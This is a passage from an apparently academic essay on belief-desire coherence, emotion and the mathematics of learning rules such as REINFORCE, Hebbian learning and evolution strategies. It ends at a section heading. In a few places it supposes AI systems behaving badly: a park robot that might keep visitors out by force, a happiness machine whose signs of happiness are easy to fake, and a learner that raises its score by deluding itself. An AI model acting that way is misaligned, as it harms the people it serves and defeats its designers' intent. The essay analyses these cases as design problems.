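Suppose a cat has a desire to be fed, a percept of an empty bowl and a belief that it has been fed. The desire and the percept are defaults, each with a constraint of +1 to the element that the cat always accepts. The desire and the belief have their fixed constraint of +1. The percept is evidence against the belief, so the constraint between those two is −1. If D, P and B are the acceptance values of the desire, the percept and the belief, and each pair counts once, then

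H = D + P + DB − PB.

H is linear in each of the three values, so intermediate values can't give a higher total than the best combination of 1s and −1s. That leaves eight combinations to check. If the cat accepts the desire and the percept and rejects the belief, it is hungry and knows it, and H = 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2. Three other states also score 2, as the first column of scores shows. The four combinations missing from the table never have the highest score.

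| State of the cat | D | P | B | All weights of size 1 | Defaults 2, evidence −2 | No defaults, evidence −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest frustration | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Believes it is fed despite the percept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Denies the percept and believes it is fed | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Drops the desire | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights, then, honest frustration ties with both kinds of wishful thinking and with thinkful wishing. Doubling the weights of the two defaults and the evidence breaks the tie, and honest frustration wins by 5 to 3. In the last column, the evidence is just as strong but the defaults are gone, and the two best states are denying the percept and dropping the desire. The defaults are needed to block these short cuts, because coherence alone would favour taking one of them. The evidence must also be strong enough for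 the percept to count against the belief. Otherwise the cat could see the empty bowl clearly and still believe that it had eaten.

Petersen limits each constraint's weight to 1, so a weight of 2 has to represent two things that favor the same outcome, such as the sight of the bowl and a pang of hunger. Under his rules, a single percept and a single desire can at best produce the four-way tie. This fits his view that nearby thoughts settle such conflicts, but it also means a creature with few senses and few aims would have little protection against deceiving itself.

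If someone fills the bowl, the cat's percept supports the belief at +2, and accepting all three thoughts scores 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 7. So as long as its constraints don't change, the cat can score higher by finding food than by changing its mind about an empty bowl.

But learning changes the constraints, which causes a further problem. Suppose the link between the percept and the belief went from −2 to +2, so that the cat treated an empty bowl as evidence that it had eaten. It could then want food, see the empty bowl, believe itself fed and score 7, the same as with a full bowl. A learner that changed the link in small steps wouldn't get there from −2, because strengthening the negative link raises the score for wanting food and correctly believing itself unfed. But a cat whose link started out weaker than −1 would already score best by believing itself fed, and every step towards +2 would raise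 that score further. Petersen allows a creature's design to restrict how far such links can move, and this example shows that the design would have to do so, at least for the links that connect the senses to the creature's most important beliefs.

### What fixes the defaults

Petersen explains the defaults by the purposes of a creature's design. The senses keep restoring a belief such as "the bowl is empty" whether or not the creature likes it, and hunger returns even if someone sincerely renounces food. Evolution gave animals a way of comparing beliefs with desires because it helped them get what they needed, and an animal that could turn off the comparison at will would lose that benefit.

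Petersen compares the objection from wishful thinking to a complaint about financial advice. If an adviser tells clients how to get money, a client could object that printing banknotes in the basement would also count as getting money. But the adviser assumes a system in which money buys things, and homemade notes don't. In the same way, people want to believe that their desires are satisfied only because they want them to be satisfied. He concludes that people should refuse an operation that would make them perfect wishful thinkers.

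This is reasonable to say about people, but Petersen openly uses the creature's external functions to defend an internal standard. He had argued that a measure of error must be available from within. Belief-desire coherence meets that requirement, but whether increasing it benefits the creature depends on how well evolution or an engineer chose the defaults.

His example of a robot that cleans a public park shows how much depends on that choice. Its designers give it several fixed aims, including picking up litter and keeping itself in working order. These aims conflict when a piece of litter lies over the edge of a cliff, and because the robot has no higher internal aim that ranks them, it has to let one default give way to the others. The same happens with perception, as when a pilot banking in cloud feels that she is flying level but learns to believe the instruments instead. But the robot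 might work out that the best way to keep the park clean is to keep all visitors out, by force if necessary. Its beliefs and desires could then fit together perfectly, and the fault would lie with designers who forgot to include a default in favour of letting people in.

### Emotions as reports of a mismatch

Petersen suggests that happiness either is high coherence between beliefs and desires or results from it, and that each unpleasant emotion signals a particular kind of incoherence. Fear might signal a clash between a desire for safety and a belief that danger is near, and guilt a clash between a desire to be good and a belief that one is bad. Thagard had treated only some emotions, such as surprise, as assessments of overall coherence, and explained the others by giving each element in a network a separate emotional value. Petersen thinks all emotions are assessments of coherence. This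 would help explain why Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his skull, had such trouble getting what he wanted afterwards. Without normal emotions, he would have lacked feedback on how he was doing.

The bowl example shows that happiness can't be just the total score. With the heavier weights, the cat that knows it is hungry scores 5 and the cat that wrongly believes it has been fed scores 3, so the first cat would be happier. A more plausible candidate is the part of the sum that comes from the desire and its matching belief, which is −1 for the first cat and +1 for the second. Petersen doesn't separate these two quantities, but a learner would have to. If it learned from the matching part alone, it could improve its score by deluding itself. Learning from the total gives some protection against that, but the total can also be high when the learner isn't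 getting what it wants.

The same kind of mismatch can also produce different emotions. Two people can both want a friend to be alive and believe that he is dead, yet one is mainly sad and the other mainly angry. Petersen could say that their other beliefs and desires differ, for instance about whether somebody was to blame. An emotion would then signal a pattern of mismatches rather than a single one.

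The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier also connected emotion with the gap between a goal and the present state, but they thought feelings depend on how fast the gap is closing compared with how fast it should be. Suppose one student has 10 chapters left to revise, expects to finish 1 today and finishes 3. Another has 3 chapters left, expects to finish them all and finishes only 1. If feelings depended on the size of the gap, the first student would feel worse, with 7 chapters left rather than 2. Carver and Scheier would expect the first to be pleased and the second disappointed, which seems closer to how people usually react.

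Subtracting expected progress from actual progress also gives the reward prediction error when reward is the reduction of a bodily deficit. Petersen's account better explains lasting unhappiness. Someone who has been lonely for years and expects no change is making exactly the progress they expected, but may still be miserable. Carver and Scheier can explain this only if the standard is the progress the person needs or feels entitled to, which may differ from the progress they predict.

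In *Tracking Emotions*, Schillaci, Ciria and Lara (2020) describe a simulated robot that monitored its own progress. The robot moved a camera with two motors and had to learn which commands produced which views. It formed its own goals from views it had already seen. For each goal, it tracked the distance between the goal view and the view it predicted its movement would produce. Schillaci and colleagues call this distance a prediction error, but it is closer to a goal mismatch, since one side of the comparison is a goal. The robot favoured goals for which the distance was falling quickly. It also used the trend in its overall error to decide how much to explore, and it outperformed versions with fixed goals and a fixed amount of random exploration. This is some evidence that the rate of progress is useful for choosing what to learn. It isn't evidence about feelings, because "emotions" was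 only the designers' name for a way of valuing progress.

### Could a creature learn a final goal?

Belief-desire coherence lets a creature revise what it wants, which again raises the puzzle about final goals, the ones a creature pursues for their own sake. Whatever standard it used to judge a new final goal would be its real final goal, and if it could revise that standard too, it would need another standard to judge the revision. Petersen traces this sort of argument back to Aristotle and Hume.

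The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the same reasoning to machines. A reinforcement learner improves its estimates of what will bring reward, but its reward function stays fixed. Bostrom preferred an agent that is uncertain what its goal is. Such an agent might give a 3 per cent chance to one way of scoring outcomes, 17 per cent to another, and so on, then act on the weighted average while it gathers evidence. In one of his examples, the agent has to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. It can learn a lot about what the envelope probably contains, but its goal of realising those values never changes.

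Petersen accepts this as a kind of learning about final goals and thinks people do it too. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. One can say that his final goal changed, or that he always wanted to be happy but had been wrong about what happiness involved. On the second description, his final goal was vague enough for experience to make it more specific.

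A designer still has to produce a goal that is vague in the right way. Petersen's proposal is to give a machine many simple goals and let coherence blend them into a complex one. He illustrates the difficulty of blending with Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the options on ten objectives. Petersen makes up scores for three:

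| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Adding the scores puts Columbia ahead by 20 to 19. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard leads by 67 to 61, and with weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia leads by 69 to 61. People worry over choices like this because they think one way of trading off the objectives would be better for them, but they don't know which. Petersen takes this as a sign that they have a further goal, something like happiness, which they have never fully specified.

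A machine meant to make people happy might have simple goals concerning smiles, laughter, self-reports, contented sighs and certain patterns in brain scans. Each sign would be easy to fake on its own. The designers would add rules about how the goals relate, for example that some rewards always outweigh others, or that a long shortage of one brings a growing penalty. Petersen hopes that the machine would then recognise one phenomenon behind most of the signs and pursue that. He calls finding the right mixture the "recipe problem", and warns that designers of a very powerful machine might get only one attempt.

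The reply doesn't stop the regress. Petersen says that maximal coherence could be called the agent's true, fixed and unlearnable goal, and that coherence still needs some goals to work on. The machine can learn how to combine its simple goals, but not whether to aim at coherence among them. The proposal does explain how something that deserves to be called a change of values can happen while the standard stays fixed. It also works only if there is one phenomenon behind the signs, and the machine might find several, or one that nobody intended. Petersen now leans towards a different account of coherence, according to a footnote that cites Peter Grünwald's work on minimum description length. On that approach, the best theory is the one that allows the shortest total description of itself and the data.

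The regress also applies only to changes that count as learning. At puberty, people come to want new things for their own sake, and they don't get these desires by testing old ones against a standard. Evolution shaped this change, so it isn't arbitrary. A creature can therefore acquire final goals without learning them, and without any internal measure of whether the new ones are better.

### Reward as evidence about one's values

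Another way to make values learnable is to treat reward as evidence about them. On this view, someone's enjoyment of an unfamiliar food is a sign that the food suits what they value, not what makes it valuable to them. They use such signs to revise their beliefs about their values, as they revise other beliefs. People sometimes talk like this, for example when they say they thought they wanted to be a lawyer and found out they didn't.

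If reward works as evidence, people should be able to explain a reward away. Suppose someone feels sick at the smell of oysters. Perhaps eating oysters really has no value for them, or perhaps an old case of food poisoning left them with a reflex. Assume that each explanation has an independent 1 in 2 chance of being true beforehand, and that either is enough to cause the nausea. Once they feel sick, the chance that oysters have no value for them rises to 2 in 3. If they then remember the food poisoning, it drops back to 1 in 2, because the reflex already accounts for the nausea. A simple reinforcement learner can't do this, because it would lower its estimate of oysters after every bout of nausea, whatever the cause.

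It is hard to say what rewards are evidence about. A thermometer reading is evidence about a temperature that exists whether or not anyone measures it, but there may be nothing in a person's brain that corresponds to their real values, apart from the rewards and the beliefs. A defender can reply that readers make correct and incorrect claims about Scrooge although he exists only in a story. But the story doesn't settle how many teeth Scrooge has, and rewards may likewise leave important questions about values open. Two people with the same history of rewards could disagree about whether to enter a machine that gives its users pleasant illusions. One might treat the pleasure as evidence of what they value and the other might treat it as a distortion, and more pleasure wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

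A person's values can also change what they find rewarding. Someone who values fitness but finds running dull may arrange to run with a friend so that it becomes enjoyable. The regress also recurs, because some rule has to determine how much a given reward should change a person's beliefs about their values. If the person learned that rule, they used another rule to learn it.

### The untested parts of the model

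Petersen's dissertation specifies the model but doesn't run it on any real task. Its main illustration is a diagram of a network with 18 units. One set of layers leads from the senses through observations to beliefs, and another leads from desires through plans to movements. Fixed links between beliefs and desires set the requirement that they match, and errors pass back through the layers to adjust the other links. Petersen points out that a realistic version would need a vast number of units, connections that loop back to earlier layers, and something to represent the effects of brain chemicals such as dopamine. Without a running version, there is no evidence that the signal would make a network learn faster, or that the network would avoid learning to represent empty bowls as full.

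A bigger gap is how thoughts with different contents come to be linked. In the bowl example, the cat already links seeing an empty bowl with not having been fed. Petersen calls his own treatment of such links "very hand-wavy". A belief-desire mismatch might help to tune them, but the creature first has to represent bowls and food, and to treat one as relevant to the other. To explain why a creature would come to treat two statements as contradictory, he ends up saying that some basic links must be built in, because they helped the creature's ancestors get what they needed. That is plausible for animals, but a language model would start instead with what it has learned from text about which statements go together. In either case, much of the intelligence is already in the links before belief-desire coherence has any effect.

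The model also has to separate beliefs from desires, because its central constraint connects the two. Petersen accepts that the boundary between them is blurred, so he sketches a second version that doesn't divide them, in which many small monitors adjust different parts of the network. He says that each monitor involves an implicit cognition and an implicit conation. This version is more realistic but makes the theory harder to test, because if any mechanism that improves a network counts as comparing a belief with a desire, no such mechanism could show that learning works without the comparison.

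Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, go further and suggest that an agent's description of the world and its evaluation of the world both arise from its goal. They draw on the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that people group things under a concept because those things serve the same purpose. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route there as the same. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes divide into those that pass the café and those that don't. The new goal changes which routes the walker distinguishes as well as how good they are. On this account, the cat would distinguish empty bowls from full ones only because it wanted to eat, so it wouldn't first perceive a neutral bowl and then compare it with a desire for food.

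Aronowitz (2024) raises a related doubt in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, arguing that values in thought aren't found only in explicit representations of value. If some of a person's values lie in which options occur to them, a network that stores each desire as a separate element will leave those values out.

A learning system without separate beliefs and desires would still need a comparison, at least in the framework that Amir and colleagues describe. They define a goal as a set of preferences over patterns of experience, and they explain learning by the statistical distance between the experiences that an agent's behaviour tends to produce and the ones it prefers. That distance is an error signal that measures departure from a goal, but neither side of the comparison has to be a separate belief or desire of the kind that Petersen's model pairs.

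## What the mathematics of learning rules requires

Some learning rules, such as supervised learning by gradient descent and temporal-difference learning, compute an error at each step. Others, such as REINFORCE, Hebbian learning and evolution strategies, can work without one, though not equally well.

### Rules that correct an error

In supervised learning, someone supplies the right answer for each example. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its output y is the weight multiplied by the input x. If the right answer is t, gradient descent changes the weight by

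Δw = η(t − y)x,

where η sets the size of the step. With a weight of 1, an input of 2 and a right answer of 6, the output is 2 and the error is 4. If η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.8 and the next output for the same input is 3.6. In a network with many layers, a procedure called backpropagation works out how each weight affected the error.

Language models learn to predict text in the same way, although the subtraction is harder to spot. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This loss depends on only one probability, but its gradient contains a subtraction. The gradient with respect to each vocabulary word's score is the probability the model gave that word, minus 1 if the word came next and minus 0 if it didn't.

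Nobody supplies the right answer in temporal-difference learning. The learner uses the error that appeared in Berg's argument,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

to correct its earlier prediction of future reward, V(s), in the light of the reward r and its next prediction, V(s′). It adds αδ to V(s), where α is the step size.

Suppose a rat runs from the start of a corridor to a bend, and from the bend to 10 pellets of food. The predictions for the start and the bend both begin at 0, α is 0.5 and there is no discounting. On the first run, δ is 0 at the bend and 10 at the food, so the prediction for the bend rises to 5. On the second run, δ is 5 when the rat reaches the bend, before it eats, and the prediction for the start rises to 2.5. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to secondary reinforcement in animals, where a stimulus that has regularly come before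 food can itself reinforce behaviour.

After enough runs, both predictions settle at 10 pellets and the prediction errors disappear, even if the rat wants 20. Temporal-difference learning needs a reward prediction error, but it does not need a signal that compares its predictions with a goal.

### Learning from rewards without comparing them

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, adjusts a policy, meaning a rule that gives each available action a probability. After the learner takes an action a and receives a reward R, it changes the policy's parameter θ by

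Δθ = αR × ∂log π(a)/∂θ,

where π(a) is the probability the policy gave to that action. The derivative indicates which way to move θ to make the action more likely, and the reward determines how far to move it.

Suppose action A always pays 11 and action B always pays 10. The policy chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so the learner chooses each action half the time. The derivative of the chosen action's log probability with respect to θ is 1 − p = 0.5 after A and −p = −0.5 after B. Multiplying by the rewards gives 5.5 after A and −5.0 after B, which average 0.25. This equals the true slope of the expected payoff, since the expected payoff is 10 + p and its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.25.

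Most versions of the rule subtract a number called a baseline from each reward before multiplying. A natural choice is the reward the learner expects, here 10.5, which makes the difference a reward prediction error. The table compares this choice with no baseline and with a very bad one.

| Baseline | Estimate after A | Estimate after B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | −5.0 | 0.25 | 27.6 |
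| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 100 | −44.5 | 45.0 | 0.25 | 2,002.6 |

The mean is the same in every row. Subtracting a baseline b lowers the estimate after A by 0.5b and raises the estimate after B by 0.5b, and these changes cancel because the two actions are equally likely. A correct average update therefore doesn't require comparing the reward with an expectation.

The comparison removes the noise from the learner's estimate of the gradient. Without a baseline, every choice of B makes B more likely, even though B is the worse action. The learner would have to average 441 choices to reduce the typical error of that estimate to 0.25, the size of the gradient. With a baseline of 10.5, a single choice is enough. Noise can also do lasting damage if the steps are large, because an early run of Bs could make A so unlikely that the learner hardly ever tries it again.

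*The Credit Assignment Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of learning without a baseline. A company earned 100,000 in a quarter and doesn't know whether that was good. It can still pay its chief executive a fixed share of the profit. This will sometimes reward bad decisions, but better decisions earn more on average.

The expected reward isn't always the best baseline. If the learner chooses A 90 per cent of the time, it expects a reward of 10.9, and using that as the baseline reduces the variance from about 9.18 to about 0.06. A baseline of 10.1 would reduce it to 0. The baseline that reduces variance the most is therefore not necessarily something the learner expects or wants.

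Without a baseline, each update depends on a single reward. No quantity in the learner represents the difference of 1 between the actions and then drives an update, and the difference shows up only in where θ ends up. A defender of the claim that learning needs an error signal might say that the comparison is still there, since the average update would be 0 if both actions gave a reward of 10, but no single update makes that comparison. The example is therefore a counterexample to the strict mathematical claim, at least for tasks that let the learner face the same choice many times. It also supports the weaker claim that an error signal can make learning much faster.

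### Strengthening connections between active cells

Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, doesn't even need a reward. It strengthens a connection when the cells on both sides of it are active together:

Δw = ηxy,

where x is the activity of the sending cell and y is the activity of the receiving cell. Suppose the sight of food always activates a cell that makes an animal approach, and the smell of food has a connection to the same cell with a weight of 0. Each cell is either active (1) or inactive (0), and η is 0.2. After the animal has seen and smelled food together five times, the smell has a weight of 1 and can activate the cell by itself. The animal can now find food in the dark.

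But suppose the smell later comes from an empty box. The smell still activates both cells, so the connection between them gets stronger. A rule that compared the food the animal expected with the food it found would weaken the connection. Hebbian learning thus improves performance only while the two cells are active together for a useful reason, much as the gosling's imprinting works only if the first moving object it sees is its mother.

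The basic rule also lets weights grow without limit. Erkki Oja's version prevents this with Δw = ηy(x − yw). One can read x − yw as an error, because yw is the input reconstructed from the receiving cell's activity. The rule can also be written as ηxy − ηy²w, which is Hebb's rule plus a decay that gets stronger when the cell is more active. A cell could implement this decay without computing x − yw. As with estimating an average from a running total, a mechanism can produce the same weight change with or without computing an error.

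### Scoring whole variants

Evolution strategies make random changes to a system and shift it towards the changes that scored well. If ε is the random noise added to each of N variants and R is each variant's score, the update is

Δθ = (α/N) Σ Rε.

For example, if one variant has a parameter 1 unit higher and scores 11, and another has it 1 unit lower and scores 10, the average of Rε is (11 − 10)/2 = 0.5, so the parameter rises. The method needs only one number for each variant, its score. It doesn't need the right answers, a prediction of the score, or information about which of a variant's actions helped.

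Researchers had long assumed that evolution strategies were too crude for models with billions of parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried the method on seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 variants at a time. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared the method with PPO, which usually relies on a learned prediction of reward, and GRPO, which compares the rewards for several answers to the same question.

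Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across the seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better GRPO setting. They raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while neither PPO nor GRPO got it above 0.5. All methods had the same number of training evaluations, but evolution strategies usually needed less than a fifth of them to match the others' final performance.

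These results come mainly from one kind of arithmetic puzzle, so they don't show that evolution strategies are generally better. They also don't show how well the method works without any comparison, because Qiu and colleagues in effect used the average score of the 30 variants as a baseline, subtracting it from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. Still, the update had no information about how far any variant was from a goal, because scores of 2, 4 and 6 become the same normalised scores as 102, 104 and 106.

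The score might come from a comparison. In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers and based the score on the difference in length between its answer and the shortest correct one. The scoring program made this comparison, but the evolution strategy received only the score and would have worked the same way with a score from any other source.

Whether such a score counts as an internal error signal depends partly on what is considered part of the learner. A language model in Qiu's experiments has no counterpart to the reward circuits inside a rat. A separate program scores each variant, never gives the variant its score as an input, and uses the scores to construct the next model.

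The score is internal to the learner only if the learner includes the training program as well as the network. Even then, a raw score isn't an error. Normalising the score compares it with the average of the other variants, but that average isn't a state the learner is supposed to reach. Including the training program in the learner therefore doesn't give the program a representation of its goal.

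| Rule | What the update uses | Comparison the rule has to make |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised gradient descent | An output and a target from outside | Output with target |
| Temporal-difference learning | A reward and two of the learner's predictions | Earlier prediction with reward plus later prediction |
| REINFORCE | A reward and the probability of the chosen action | None, though a baseline reduces noise |
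| Hebbian learning | Activity on both sides of a connection | None |
| Evolution strategies | A score and the random change for each variant | None, though normalising the scores helps |

### Deciding what to correct

Even a learner with an accurate error signal has to work out what to change, which is known as the credit assignment problem. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the decisive mistake on move 12. REINFORCE can address this by strengthening every action that came before a reward. Useless actions also get credit, but over enough games they precede losses as well as wins. Temporal-difference learning can react sooner, because a bad move lowers the predicted chance of winning before the game ends.

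A learning system can credit the wrong parts of itself for good results. In the 1970s, the computer scientist John Holland designed systems of small rules that paid one another. The rules that produced good results received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated them. According to *The Credit Assignment Problem*, some rules accumulated money by activating useful rules that would have done as well without them.

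The post also explains why learning to act is harder than learning to predict. Someone who predicts 3 and observes 5 knows that the prediction should have been higher, but someone who acts and earns 3 doesn't know what another action would have earned. The post tentatively suggests that learners have to get this missing information from predictions of how good their situation is. It accepts that rules like REINFORCE are an exception, but argues that they depend on repeatedly encountering the same kinds of situation. An animal that rarely faces the same choice twice would need predictions, and therefore prediction errors, much more.

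Comparing rewards can also go wrong. The post describes an agent, designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that undoes recent changes to its strategy if its average reward since making them is lower than its lifetime average. If all rewards gradually fell for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, it would keep undoing improvements.

A rule that compares an expectation with an outcome must also determine which state is the outcome. The brain is always active, and nothing automatically marks one pattern of activity as the result of an earlier one. LibreTexts' *When, Exactly, is there an Outcome that should Drive Learning*, a page from a neuroscience textbook by O'Reilly, Munakata and colleagues, calls this the biggest remaining question for error-driven learning. It describes four kinds of case: a parent corrects a child who misnames an object, a child silently expects a word and then hears what someone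 says, an infant pushes food off a high chair and expects to see it fall, and a network tries to reconstruct an input it has just received.

If the infant's brain took its state just before the food landed as the outcome, it would learn that pushing food off the chair makes no noise. One proposal in the textbook is that the brain predicts what will happen next in regular cycles of about 100 milliseconds. Another is that a burst of dopamine marks an outcome worth learning from. In either case, something other than the error has to control when the brain makes the comparison.

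### What regulators and general agents must contain

Several well-known theorems show that any system that does a certain task well must contain a certain structure. They therefore come closer to establishing mathematical necessity than the success of any single learning rule does. Most of them, however, concern models of the environment rather than error signals. A model can predict that a room will cool when someone opens a window, but an error signal arises only when something compares a prediction or a goal with what happens.

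The oldest result is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lowest when the outcomes vary least. Suppose a regulator's actions in one state of the system sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in any given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and the simplest such regulator takes just one action in each state. Conant and Ashby called it a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states.

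The theorem in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby noted that more complicated regulators could be equally successful without being models in their sense. Such a model is only a function from the system's states to the regulator's, and the function can be constant, so a regulator that always did the same thing could qualify. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which doesn't include a goal, since a room that is always at 40 degrees has the same entropy as one that is always at 20.

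Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement for the original good regulator theorem that uses a different kind of model. If an agent keeps itself and its surroundings within a set of good states, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs that change consistently with new inputs. These beliefs may be trivial. The observer chooses which states are good, such as temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees for a thermostat. On this account, neither the model nor the goal has to be a separate part of the agent.

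Conant and Ashby also argue against relying on error. A cow's brain has a centre that generates heat when its blood gets too cold. But when icy air passes over the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since an error has to occur before the regulator can respond to it. Their argument is about control, not learning. The cow's response to cold skin could become less accurate as its coat or body fat changed, and its blood temperature would then be useful for adjusting the response.

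The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s, applies to a controller that must hold a room at a set temperature. Suppose the room steadily loses 3 kilowatts of heat and the heater supplies 1 kilowatt for each degree the room is below the setting. The room will settle 3 degrees below the setting, because the heater replaces the lost heat only when the error is that large. If the controller instead adds up the error over time and sets the heat according to the total, the heat can rise to 3 kilowatts and stay there after the error has reached 0.

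The running total works because it can hold a constant value, and the heat loss is constant. The general principle, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, is that a controller must contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbances if it is to remove the error completely and keep doing so when conditions vary. If the disturbance rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller must contain an oscillator. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, points out that the principle needs some extra condition, because a system that always outputs 0 is perfectly regulated and contains no model. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) describes one assumption in a later version of the theorem as difficult to motivate.

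Francis and Wonham's theorem also requires the controller to receive feedback about the variable it regulates. Of these results, it comes closest to proving that a system needs an error signal. It applies to controllers that must eventually bring an error to exactly 0, even when the details of the system they control change slightly. A controller that adjusts its heat output to a draught in this way could be said to learn a little. But the theorem doesn't cover a learner such as REINFORCE, which only has to get better at something.

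*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can pursue many different goals. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of attempts, and an agent can choose between two goals. It can press the left button and then try the door 100 times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or press the right button and succeed if the door opens more than k times. A competent agent will press the right button when k is 50 and the left button when k is 90. By varying k and finding where the agent switches, an observer can estimate that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

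The theorem generalises this to every transition in the environment. If an agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, on goals with up to n stages, then its choices determine each transition probability P to within

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here δ is a failure rate, not a temporal-difference error. If δ is 0.1 and goals can have 101 stages, an observer can find the door's probability to within about 0.07, or to within about 0.007 with 10,001 stages. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action need not contain such a model. Their main proof assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

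Richens and colleagues acknowledge that finding information about the world in an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent consults a model when it plans. Their proof makes no assumptions about training, so it would apply to an agent produced by supervised learning or by an evolution strategy. The agent needs to take its current goal as an input, because it has to behave differently for different goals. It doesn't need to measure how far it is from reaching the goal, and it can satisfy the theorem's conditions after its weights have stopped changing.

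### Goals written as rewards

The reward hypothesis, stated by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that pursuing any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If this is true, it might seem that any creature with a goal must have something like an error signal. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

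Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories of observations and actions, including gambles between histories. They prove that a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Any two options are comparable, even if only as equally good.
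- Preferences don't go round in circles.
- A preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third.
- If one option is at least as good as a second, which is at least as good as a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second.
- Adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

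Ordinary-looking goals can violate these axioms. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy on average. Plan A makes 5 deliveries and uses 10 units. Plan B makes 8 but uses 12, which exceeds the limit, so A is better. Now suppose that on half of all days, chosen by a coin toss, the robot stays in and uses no energy. A then averages 2.5 deliveries for 5 units, and B averages 4 for 6 units. Both are within the limit, so B is now better, and this reversal violates the third axiom. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that aversion to risk can violate the fifth.

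The first axiom excludes people who can't compare two goods at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. Raiffa's choice between universities would fit the hypothesis only if some amount of research were worth some amount of culture to him. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) identifies other tasks that no reward based only on the current state and action can express. For example, an agent that moves between two rooms might have to take a different action in each, with either arrangement acceptable. Rewards that made both arrangements optimal would make each action optimal in each room, so taking the same action in both rooms would be optimal too.

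Even where the hypothesis holds, it doesn't imply that learning needs an error signal. Bowling and colleagues allow the reward to come either from the agent's own observations or from an outside observer. A reward also needn't have a target. If a thermostat receives −3 when the room is 3 degrees from the setting, its reward measures a gap. But if a robot receives 1 for every delivery and can make any number of them, a total of 50 doesn't show how far it is from a target, and it can still learn to make 60. Petersen's requirement that feedback measure the distance to a goal state therefore doesn't fit goals of getting as much of something as possible.

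Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) argue in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* that maximising reward isn't enough for intelligent behaviour when an agent's current observations leave out something it needs to know. They propose that such an agent also needs a drive towards coherence, by which they mean a good fit between the agent and its environment. Unlike Petersen's coherence, which holds among thoughts inside a creature, theirs can involve objects outside the agent. An example is the notebook where Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease in a philosophical thought experiment, writes down a museum's address.

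Harutyunyan and colleagues base their argument on credit assignment. Otto gets no reward when he writes down an address, and any benefit may come much later, only if he reads the note. An ordinary reinforcement learner could discover the value of writing notes by chance, but they think it would do so slowly and unreliably. They accept that organising one's surroundings can eventually increase reward, so their argument better supports the claim that reward is an inefficient guide than the claim that some other goal is strictly necessary.

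They also describe the drive as reducing a kind of tension that an agent experiences when something doesn't yet make sense. This tension sounds like an error signal, but it measures confusion rather than distance from a desired result. They distinguish the drive from minimising free energy, a measure related to surprise, because they want the agent to seek out confusion to resolve it. They suggest representing the tension with complex numbers but leave the full mathematics to later work, so no one can yet test whether a learner with this signal would do better than one without it.

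## Whether prediction error can supply motivation without separate goals

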